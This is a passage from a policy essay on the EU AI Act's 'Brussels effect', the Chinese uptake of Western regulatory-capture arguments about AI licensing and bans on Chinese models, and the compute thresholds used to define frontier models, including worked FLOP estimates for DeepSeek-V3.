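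General-purpose models are harder to divide into regional versions. Developers train such a model once, at great expense, and seldom train another for Europe, so a duty to document the training data or test for dangerous abilities applies to the model that everyone uses. On Bradford's theory, the Act's chapter on these models is therefore the most likely to change practice worldwide. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, an early analysis of the draft, was cautious about the rest of the Act, forecasting more EU influence over some online platforms but only a moderate effect on regulation elsewhere.

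### Rules in place of an industry

Su and Shen come closest to describing the Brussels effect as discourse power. In *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗?* (Will the EU's AI governance scheme produce a "Brussels effect"?), they call it a mechanism for forming "discourse and rules", through which the EU leads in regulating new fields. They observe that the EU trails the United States and China in AI development and investment, but argue that becoming the accepted setter of norms would give it more influence in international negotiations and set a precedent for other countries. They expected the process to be long and difficult, partly because countries with stronger industries were writing rival rules.

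Brookings reported that some EU policymakers thought setting a worldwide standard was a critical goal of the Act. But Su and Shen also describe a domestic purpose that does not depend on influence abroad. EU lawmakers based the Act on the treaty article used to harmonise national laws for the single market, and they wanted to stop member states from passing conflicting AI laws.

The Act also binds Europeans, which counts against reading it simply as a tool of European advantage. Its high-risk list covers AI used by European welfare offices, courts, border guards and police, although the Act exempts military and national security uses. A study that Su and Shen cite estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth, though other economists disputed the figure. In July 2025 Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other European companies asked for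 a two-year delay to key duties, which they probably would not have done if the Act mainly burdened their foreign rivals.

The drafters also gave way to objections, some of them American. Zhou Yijiang (2025) of Tongji University argues in *超越游说* ("Beyond Lobbying") that US technology companies, which had failed to soften the GDPR, markedly influenced the AI Act and its implementing rules. Europe depends on their technology, and its regulators depend on their expertise. The companies used this dependence by showing that they could place investment and products elsewhere, by recasting the debate as one about innovation, and by getting the US government to apply pressure. If Zhou is right, US companies shaped some of the rules that the EU exports, which makes it hard to treat the Act as the expression of a single European interest.

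China had required labels on certain AI-generated images, audio and video since January 2023, almost a year before EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Chinese regulators reached much the same rule on deepfakes as the EU without wishing to promote European values.

In *人工智能治理需要什么样的国际条约?*, Shen Wei and Wu Bingxuan (2025) extend the power reading to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which they see as an attempt to strengthen the Brussels effect of European AI law. They judge it a poor model for a treaty because of its drafting and limited membership, and want China to help write a better one. But the Council of Europe is a separate body from the EU, and the United States, an unlikely partner in spreading EU rules, took part in the negotiations and signed the convention in September 2024.

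### A model for Chinese law and a cost for exporters

Other Chinese lawyers treated the Act as something to learn from. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), list five weaknesses in China's approach to AI law: unclear goals, an incomplete structure, uncertainty over which body regulates, rigid methods and gaps in jurisdiction. Drawing on the EU's experience, they recommend a clear minimum standard for safety and a law that sets out general provisions before specific ones. They also warn against defining security so broadly that it hurts industry. They want to learn from the EU partly to raise China's own discourse power in AI governance. This makes sense if the EU owes its influence partly to having a detailed law that others can read and copy.

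Zhang Guangwei's *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示* (2024) examines the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new system under official supervision before selling it. Zhang welcomes the sandbox as a way for small firms to enter the market, but he finds gaps in the EU's version. For instance, participants get no relief from liability if a test harms someone, and the rules on using data are incomplete. He wants China to adopt sandboxes with goals set for each industry.

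Chinese scholars have also drafted complete AI laws. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, and another, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in March 2024. The government has enacted neither. Both texts regulate one class of AI more strictly, as the EU does with high-risk systems, but their mechanisms resemble Chinese law more closely. The 2023 text requires a permit for anything on a "negative list", which China's foreign investment rules also use. The 2024 text uses the category of "critical" AI, similar to critical infrastructure in the Cybersecurity Law. The idea of graded duties may come partly from the EU, but a lawyer trained in Chinese administrative law could have arrived at it without reading the EU draft.

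By 2025, scholars' advice was shifting from the content of the Act to how EU law spreads. In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*, Shen Wei and Chenxu Anli (2025) suggest that China take advantage of its quick-response rules, which address one use of AI at a time, and let them spill over into international law. In *欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢*, Zhang Qi (2026) finds the Act so complex, and so dependent on well-staffed authorities, that few other jurisdictions could adopt it whole, and recommends borrowing individual tools instead.

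For companies, the Act is mainly an expense. Jia Ruizhe and Li Yang (2025) examined its effects on Beijing's technology sector in *欧盟《人工智能法案》对北京市科技产业的影响及应对* and warned of a new "small yard" with "high walls" in frontier technology, echoing Washington's "small yard, high fence" slogan for its technology controls. The comparison goes too far in one respect. American export controls single out China, and a Chinese buyer cannot avoid them by changing its conduct, whereas a Chinese company can sell in Europe by meeting the same duties as a German or American one.

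Researchers at Shanghai International Studies University combine the commercial and political readings in *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告*, a July 2026 guide for Shanghai firms expanding abroad. They write that the EU restrains AI giants through privacy and competition law and promotes its values of human-centred AI and human rights abroad. A company that follows such advice is obeying European law in Europe. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this extraterritorial reach as one of four things that people call the Brussels effect. A Shanghai firm would be an example of Bradford's de facto effect only if it also changed what it sells in Shanghai or Jakarta.

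### The "Brussels Mirage"

Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng, of East China Normal University in Shanghai, doubt that the Act will have much effect abroad. Their article on the "Brussels Mirage" appeared in the first issue of Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), a journal launched at Fudan University in June. They take the phrase from the legal scholar Anna-Julia Saiger, who applied it to the Act in 2025, and add an explanation they call technological disempowerment. They argue that a regulator without its own technology ends up with "norms without technology, order without foundation".

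The Act states many duties in words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" and leaves the detail to technical standards written by private European bodies. The Commission wanted those standards by April 2025, but in August 2024 the chair of a working group confirmed an eight-month delay. Membership fees keep many civil society groups out of the work, so engineers used to machine safety end up setting the limits on discrimination and privacy. Saiger added that countries with the leading technology could shape the standards from inside, in which case they would be influencing Brussels.

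Yu and Shu then turn to enforcement, where member states have moved at different speeds. Denmark opened a regulatory sandbox in 2024, while Greece had yet to announce a plan. Companies have also resisted. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. On the spread of rules abroad, they stress the American turn against regulation under President Trump, who revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025.

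Yu and Shu attribute all this to Europe's weak industry. They report that American firms released about 73 percent of the world's leading large models in 2025 and Chinese firms 15 percent, while European cloud companies held under 5 percent of the market. These figures by themselves are not evidence against a Brussels effect, since Bradford's theory concerns European customers rather than European suppliers. Yu and Shu's better evidence connects weak industry to the Brussels effect by showing how it exposes the regulator to pressure. A regulator is easier to pressure when it cannot write its own standards and its economy needs the companies it regulates. That weakens its regulatory capacity and its will to keep rules strict, which are two of Bradford's conditions.

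The law that postponed the high-risk duties supports Yu and Shu on this point, because the EU had written obligations that neither its standards bodies nor its member states could put into practice on time. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Yu and Shu write at one point that the EU "adopted" it that month, but the European Parliament settled its position only on 26 March 2026, the last step they cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

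Yu and Shu also cite the Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which found that the Omnibus text closely followed the lobbying positions of large technology companies. European industry had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to tell whose pressure decided the matter.

The Omnibus is weaker evidence for the larger claim that the Act will have little influence abroad. It postpones the high-risk duties, but these were never very likely to have a worldwide effect, because companies could limit their compliance to Europe. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. EU lawmakers also used the Omnibus to add bans, from December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Yu and Shu had predicted that the EU would loosen procedures and timing while keeping its impulse to regulate new harms.

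These scholars advise China not to hurry into a comprehensive AI law. It already has statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, which it can revise one at a time. The EU's trouble with standards is a fair argument for waiting, but delays caused by poor preparation don't settle whether hiring software or medical AI needs rules like the EU's.

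### What has spread

Few governments have copied the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found three partial cases soon after the Act took effect. Canada had been working since 2022 on a similar bill, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with EU-style risk classes in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, adopting the European language of "risk" and "transparency" but not the heavy checks before launch. Yu and Shu add that Japan chose a law to promote AI, and that Singapore and India mostly issue non-binding guidance. The GDPR spread much further, influencing data protection laws in Asia, Africa and the Americas.

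The Act's vocabulary has thus spread more easily than its obligations. In discourse-power terms this still gives the EU some influence, since a Korean official who sorts AI systems by risk is using a European category. But South Korea kept the parts that suited it, and no European authority can correct its use of the terms. The Korean law fits the Brussels effect less well than it fits "experimentalist" governance, in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other's attempts. Crum (2025) contrasts the two accounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*.

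The evidence for a Brussels effect is stronger among companies, where the theory predicts it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all signed the code of practice that Meta rejected, and even xAI accepted its safety chapter. Their models are largely the same in every country, so a test run to satisfy the code also covers users elsewhere. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their own procedures for testing models for dangerous abilities in 2023, before the Act was final. They had already promised much of what the code required, so signing it added little burden. Meta thought the burden too great. European officials wanted to influence all of these companies, but each company's decision depended on how burdensome it expected the code to be.

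If market convenience drives the Brussels effect, any government with a large enough market could in principle produce a similar one, and Shen and Chenxu hope China can. China has the customers, the regulators and, on political content, very strict rules. But its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt those offered only abroad. A Chinese developer can therefore run one version at home and another overseas. Zhao found companies separating their European business in the same way.

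## Chinese use of the Western regulatory-capture critique, from 2023

US technology companies spent the early 2020s lobbying Brussels to soften the AI Act. In Washington in 2023, however, critics accused parts of the same industry of asking for regulation in order to shut out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture, or 监管俘获 (*jianguan fuhuo*) in Chinese. Because the charge came from prominent computer scientists in the United States and concerned American firms, it was useful to Chinese writers who already suspected that Western definitions of danger served particular interests.

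### Stigler's theory and a variant

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the theory in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, whereas most people assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. A government can do things a firm can't do alone, such as paying it subsidies, keeping newcomers out, suppressing substitute products and fixing prices. Firms organise and pay for political support because they are few and each stands to gain a lot. The losses are spread so thinly across their many customers that most never notice.

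One of Stigler's tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, officially to protect the roads. Stigler found that the limits were also lower where railways carried goods over short distances, and so competed more directly with trucks, and higher where many farmers owned trucks.

Bruce Yandle, another American economist, described a variant in 1983. Parts of the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason for the law. Bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups did not need to conspire or even speak to each other. The Baptists could therefore be sincere while the bootleggers profited, and neither fact is evidence against the other.

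### Licences and extinction in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that regulation of AI was essential. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI has Stopped Caring about Open AI Altogether*, he asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke AI companies' permits, and was probably "just trying to shoo away the competition". The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* also looked for a commercial reason behind the industry's sudden interest in rules.

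A licence can protect large companies because much of its cost, such as lawyers, tests and paperwork, is the same for small applicants. Licensing is even harder on the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once the files are public, the developer can't withdraw them or police their use. If a licence made developers answer for later misuse, few could afford to publish a model.

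OpenAI said within days of the hearing that companies and open-source projects below a significant level of capability should not need licences. This partly answers the charge, since most start-ups would have been exempt. But a small rival would have needed a licence just as its models became good enough to threaten OpenAI.

A one-sentence statement released two weeks after the hearing said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning (Goudarzi, 2023). It did not propose licences or any other rule. Critics connected the statement to the hearing, arguing that fear of extinction creates demand for rules that large firms profit from.

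The best-known of these critics was Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the Google Brain research team. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported an interview that autumn in which he said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He added that lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, warned that a small number of companies would control AI if their attempt at regulatory capture succeeded. He told Hinton that both Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher who had warned of extinction, were "inadvertently helping" these companies, which in Yandle's terms makes them the Baptists.

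Ng gave a more detailed case in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted late in 2023. He granted that some people who spread fears of catastrophe were sincere, but he argued that others could benefit from those fears. Large companies could use licensing or burdensome reporting duties to "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits could raise money to fight "phantoms" of their own making, and individuals could earn speaking fees. He supported regulating applications such as medical devices and lending software, whatever model they contained, and wanted governments to demand more openness from companies with large audiences. Large companies would have borne most of the cost of complying with the openness rules.

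Ng also argued that the danger was tiny. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000 over a century, the chance that other AI systems fail to stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical, and the inputs are his own guesses. The second is probably too low, because if one leading system adopted such a goal, the others would have had similar training and might share the fault. Still, his argument is about the size of the risk and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

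Ng and LeCun also had commercial interests. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away the weights of its Llama models while its competitors sold access to theirs.

### What Chinese writers took from the critics

Chinese readers already knew Ng, who had been chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). LeCun appears in Chinese policy writing by 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that an open-weight model could come close to the leading American ones. Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong (2025), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cite him in an article comparing open and closed models for the academy's *Bulletin*. They use his remark, taken from a Chinese business newspaper, that open models had brought the democratisation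 of technology forward by several years and given small companies powerful models to build on.

Zheng and Li do not repeat LeCun's accusation that firms use safety rules to gain a monopoly. They warn that closed models tend towards monopoly, keep out universities and small firms, and leave users dependent on one supplier, but they attribute this to secrecy about technology and data. They also list the dangers of open models, including malicious use and attackers who study the published code for weaknesses. They conclude that governments should respect each developer's choice between open and closed models.

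Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, comes closer to Stigler in an August 2026 interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She says the divisions among Silicon Valley firms "turn chiefly on business model and market position". She reports that start-ups and their investors fear that only large companies will be able to afford model registration, safety evaluation and legal liability. This is Ng's ladder argument, though Cai does not cite him or use the term regulatory capture. She describes Anthropic, which sells closed models, as giving greater weight to safety, and does not suggest that this is a pretence.

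The accusation of bad faith is much plainer in the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang Yiyi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that Washington's interest in banning Chinese models reflects anxiety about losing a technological monopoly and global hegemony. Two of them, Ma Jihua and Zhou Mi, see the aim as protecting American monopoly profits and the power to set rules. Ng complained that certain firms were using the American government against their rivals, many of them American, whereas in the *Global Times* version the United States is using restrictions against China.

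The experts may not have got the idea from Ng. Chinese writers on discourse power had long made much the same argument about human rights, and would probably have read AI restrictions this way without him. The *Global Times* did draw on American reporting, however. Zhang relays an Axios report that US companies were turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper and nearly as good. A reader can easily conclude that the sellers of the more expensive models wanted protection.

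### Kimi K3 and the proposed bans

The dispute over Chinese open-weight models was under way by March 2025, when OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled in a submission to the White House and proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban models produced in China. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays the Axios report, the Commerce Department drafted rules that summer to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them.

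In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the best American ones in several areas. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, reported that such models were spreading abroad and worrying Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its own model on the answers of Fable, one of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. Officials discussed options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

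The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role and that it wanted a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power. In The Week's *AI*, the founder Suhail Doshi says regulation would be "great for Anthropic".

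Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had moved to OpenAI, predicted that officials would rely on vague warnings: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." His remark that there was "a happy middle ground" sounds more like advice than a forecast. Cai likewise expected that procurement rules, security advisories and public pressure could exclude Chinese models without a formal ban.

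The capture argument is stronger against a ban on Chinese models than it was against the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023, which would have regulated OpenAI along with everyone else. A ban would put no burden on OpenAI and Anthropic and would send customers back to them. It would also do little against criminals, who could keep using weights they had already downloaded.

It would do more to address some other concerns. A federal agency has reason to worry about hidden flaws in software from a rival state, and Moonshot's alleged distillation would wrong Anthropic even if K3 were perfectly safe. But most outsiders cannot check the distillation claim themselves, because Anthropic holds the records of who queried its models. Anthropic's commercial interest in the claim is a good reason to ask for independent confirmation.

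### Do Washington and its AI companies want the same thing?

The Chinese version requires the premise that the American state and its leading AI firms share an aim. Ng's did not, because he could treat the government as a neutral body that lobbyists had misled. Without that premise, "Anthropic would profit from this rule" does not imply "the United States is using this rule to hold China back".

The two share some aims. Cai points to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for exporting American chips, models, software and standards to allies as a package. Every Washington faction she describes accepts that China is the main competitor. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China a "critical asset" for US AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

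But in June 2026 the same government restricted leading American AI companies. On 12 June Anthropic announced that Washington had ordered it to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. Shortly afterwards, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

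In *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*, Dong Jing (董静) told Chinese readers that Silicon Valley feared the government was "weaponising" regulation against AI companies that depend on foreign staff. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank, called the June order the start of "backdoor" AI licensing.

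This was close to what Altman had proposed, but it didn't protect OpenAI or Anthropic from Chinese competition. Dawn describes growing interest in open models, particularly Chinese ones, among customers who had seen Washington cut off a closed model overnight. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June, though rising prices had been driving customers away before the order. Stigler's theory explains the result, because a restriction on entry protects firms only if it also covers substitutes, and Washington had no control over weights published in China. To be protected, OpenAI and Anthropic would also have needed restrictions on Chinese models.

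The firms were also divided over a ban. The Decoder's first report lists Google among the companies that restrictions would protect, but its later report lists Google with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta as lobbying against them. Some 200 smaller technology firms signed a letter opposing curbs, and the White House backed off. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the White House had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Zhou expected narrower measures, such as procurement bans and support for American open models.

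A more modest version of the Chinese argument fits these events better. Security officials may want restrictions because they fear China, and closed-model companies because they fear losing customers, without either group directing the other. In Yandle's terms, the officials would be the Baptists. This version still explains why the proposals burden Chinese firms, without assuming a single American plan. It also means that some supporters of the restrictions believe in the danger.

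### Three replies to the capture argument

Many people who warn of extinction do not profit from AI companies. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Ng's point about fundraising and speaking fees is a partial answer, but it applies equally to critics of AI risk warnings, who also raise money and give paid talks. If every form of attention counts as a stake, everyone in the debate has one, and the accusation gives no reason to trust one speaker over another.

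AI companies have also opposed the kind of rules that critics accuse them of seeking. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models and spared most small firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous for American leadership. This counts against the claim that OpenAI wanted strict licensing all along, although a firm can favour a rule when it is well ahead and oppose it once the rule would slow it down.

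Capture can also mean too little regulation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The 17 policy experts they interviewed worried mainly that companies would leave the United States with no AI rules, weak ones or lopsided ones. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued in November 2023 that the rules critics called capture were gentle, and that some challengers to the big companies were also asking the government to intervene.

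The third reply is that a company's motive for raising a risk does not determine whether the risk exists. The June order depended on whether users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and use it to find weaknesses in software. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI services, had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the software weaknesses were minor and that other public models could find them too. Engineers can test that by giving several models the same tasks, and Amazon's reasons for making the report would not change the results.

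### Chinese scientists who accept the risk

Some Chinese scientists had endorsed the extinction warning from the start. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2023 statement. In May 2024 Zhang co-wrote an article in *Science* with Hinton, Bengio, the eminent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who chairs the committee behind China's 2019 AI principles. The article said governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems. Yao and Xue had no market position at OpenAI or Google to protect, so American business strategy does not explain their support for licensing.

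Xue also advised a study by Jia Kai, Zhao Jing, Fu Hongyu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Source AI*, that strongly favours open source. They surveyed 1,136 Chinese participants in open-source AI through ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing platform. Asked why they would choose a closed model, 43 percent said it gave better control of *anquan* risks, which can mean safety or security, while 32 percent gave that reason for choosing an open one. Unknown *anquan* risks were also the most commonly named obstacle to open source, at 37 percent. The respondents used an open-source platform, and several of the researchers worked for Alibaba, which publishes its own open models, so neither group had an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

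The survey did not ask about extinction, and most respondents probably had more ordinary failures in mind. Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, addressed graver dangers after the Fable order. In *当AI模型被按下暂停键* (2026), an article on the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), he says that jailbroken models could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier to carry out. He mentions the American soldier who consulted ChatGPT about explosives before a blast outside a Trump hotel. Zhang treats the danger as real, although the article also covers the rivalry between the companies and includes the objection that access limits bind only law-abiding users, which could widen the gap between attackers and defenders.

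Cai wants the two governments to work out common tests for frontier models, covering software vulnerabilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI agents that depart from human objectives. In the same interview, she says that American companies' positions follow their business models.

Beijing, too, has security concerns about open models. Analysts at China Policy say the Chinese government built much of its AI success on open source and now wants to bring that ecosystem onshore and standardise it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are dangerous, China will not want them to be open either. Restrictions by Beijing would hurt Chinese open-weight developers, and their purpose could not be to protect American companies.

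## Compute thresholds and the definition of frontier models, from October 2023

Rules for the most powerful AI models, including the licences Altman proposed, need a definition of which models they cover. Since October 2023, American and European lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds, which cover a model if its developer used more than a set number of calculations to train it. A threshold can determine whether a Chinese developer has the same duties as OpenAI, so it is a good test of the suspicion that Western definitions favour those who wrote them.

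Lawmakers want a numerical threshold because "frontier model" is too loose a term to enforce. It usually means one of the most capable models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, uses the term this way and lists seven: the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, and China's DeepSeek V4. Such a list is open to dispute, and most of its entries will be out of date within a year. Sexton accepts training compute as a "workable proxy" for now, but wants definitions based on what models can do.

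### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers train a language model by passing text through it in small pieces called tokens and adjusting the model's parameters after each batch. Each parameter takes part in about two operations as a token passes through, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. This gives a rule of thumb:

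training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek published the figures for its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a small part of the model, so about 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

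DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. Counting all 671 billion parameters, rather than only those active for each token, would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold.

The other method multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 10^10 seconds, on Nvidia's H800. At top speed, an H800 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the upper limit is 1 to 2 × 10^25 operations. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, and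 the two methods agree if these ran at between a sixth and a third of top speed.

The methods can still differ in what they count. According to a recital in the EU Act, the total includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent and other companies often repeat it later. The choice hardly matters for V3, because everything after the main run took about 4 percent of the chip time, but it could matter a great deal to a company just below the threshold.

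### Why regulators use compute

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the fullest defence of using compute thresholds. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text, and better prediction tends to bring broader abilities. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A cloud company can confirm the amount without learning how the model works. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers.

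They also thought compute was a crude measure of risk and wanted regulators to use it only as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold would come to the regulator's attention and have to be tested, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed.

### The thresholds and what became of them

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
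| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | 10^25 | Model tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10^26 | Licence to export a closed model's weights | Unenforced from May 2025, then repealed |
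| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Risk reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California | Takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 operations for models as a stopgap, to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined a replacement (Federal Register, 2023). The order also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity would take eleven or twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The two figures are easy to confuse. A 2024 Chinese article on Laoyaoba, a chip-industry news site, mistakes the model threshold for a speed, giving it as 10^26 operations *per second*.

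A model above the EU threshold of 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company that makes it can try to show that it does not, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as amended to July 2026), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. It must amend the threshold when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission said that the threshold was meant to capture "the most advanced models", which only a handful of companies were then making.

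California and New York did not copy the European power to designate smaller models. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of at least $100 million. Its successor, SB 53, reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The department had told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding it. A new export rule restoring earlier licence requirements for chips took effect on 19 November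 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) describes the new rule as the formal repeal.

By then the Trump administration was defining frontier models differently. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which agencies use classified tests of a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model." Developers of covered models may volunteer them for up to 30 days of government review before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define the term.

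### Where Chinese models fall

DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. If DeepSeek's own comparison is even roughly right, V3 was close to the frontier in ability but far from it in training compute, the legal measure.

No reliable public estimate of training compute seems to exist for Kimi K3, the 2026 model at the centre of the dispute over bans. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a China Daily article republished by CISS, a Tsinghua University security institute, cites the model as proof that China's frontier abilities are advancing quickly, but gives no compute figure. Moonshot reported that its 2025 model, Kimi K2, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3. A model with 100 billion active parameters would pass the EU line after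 about 17 trillion tokens and the American line after about 170 trillion. The rule of thumb leaves out training after the main run, which took only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours, but developers now use much more compute on trial-and-error training at that stage.

### Do thresholds protect the leaders?

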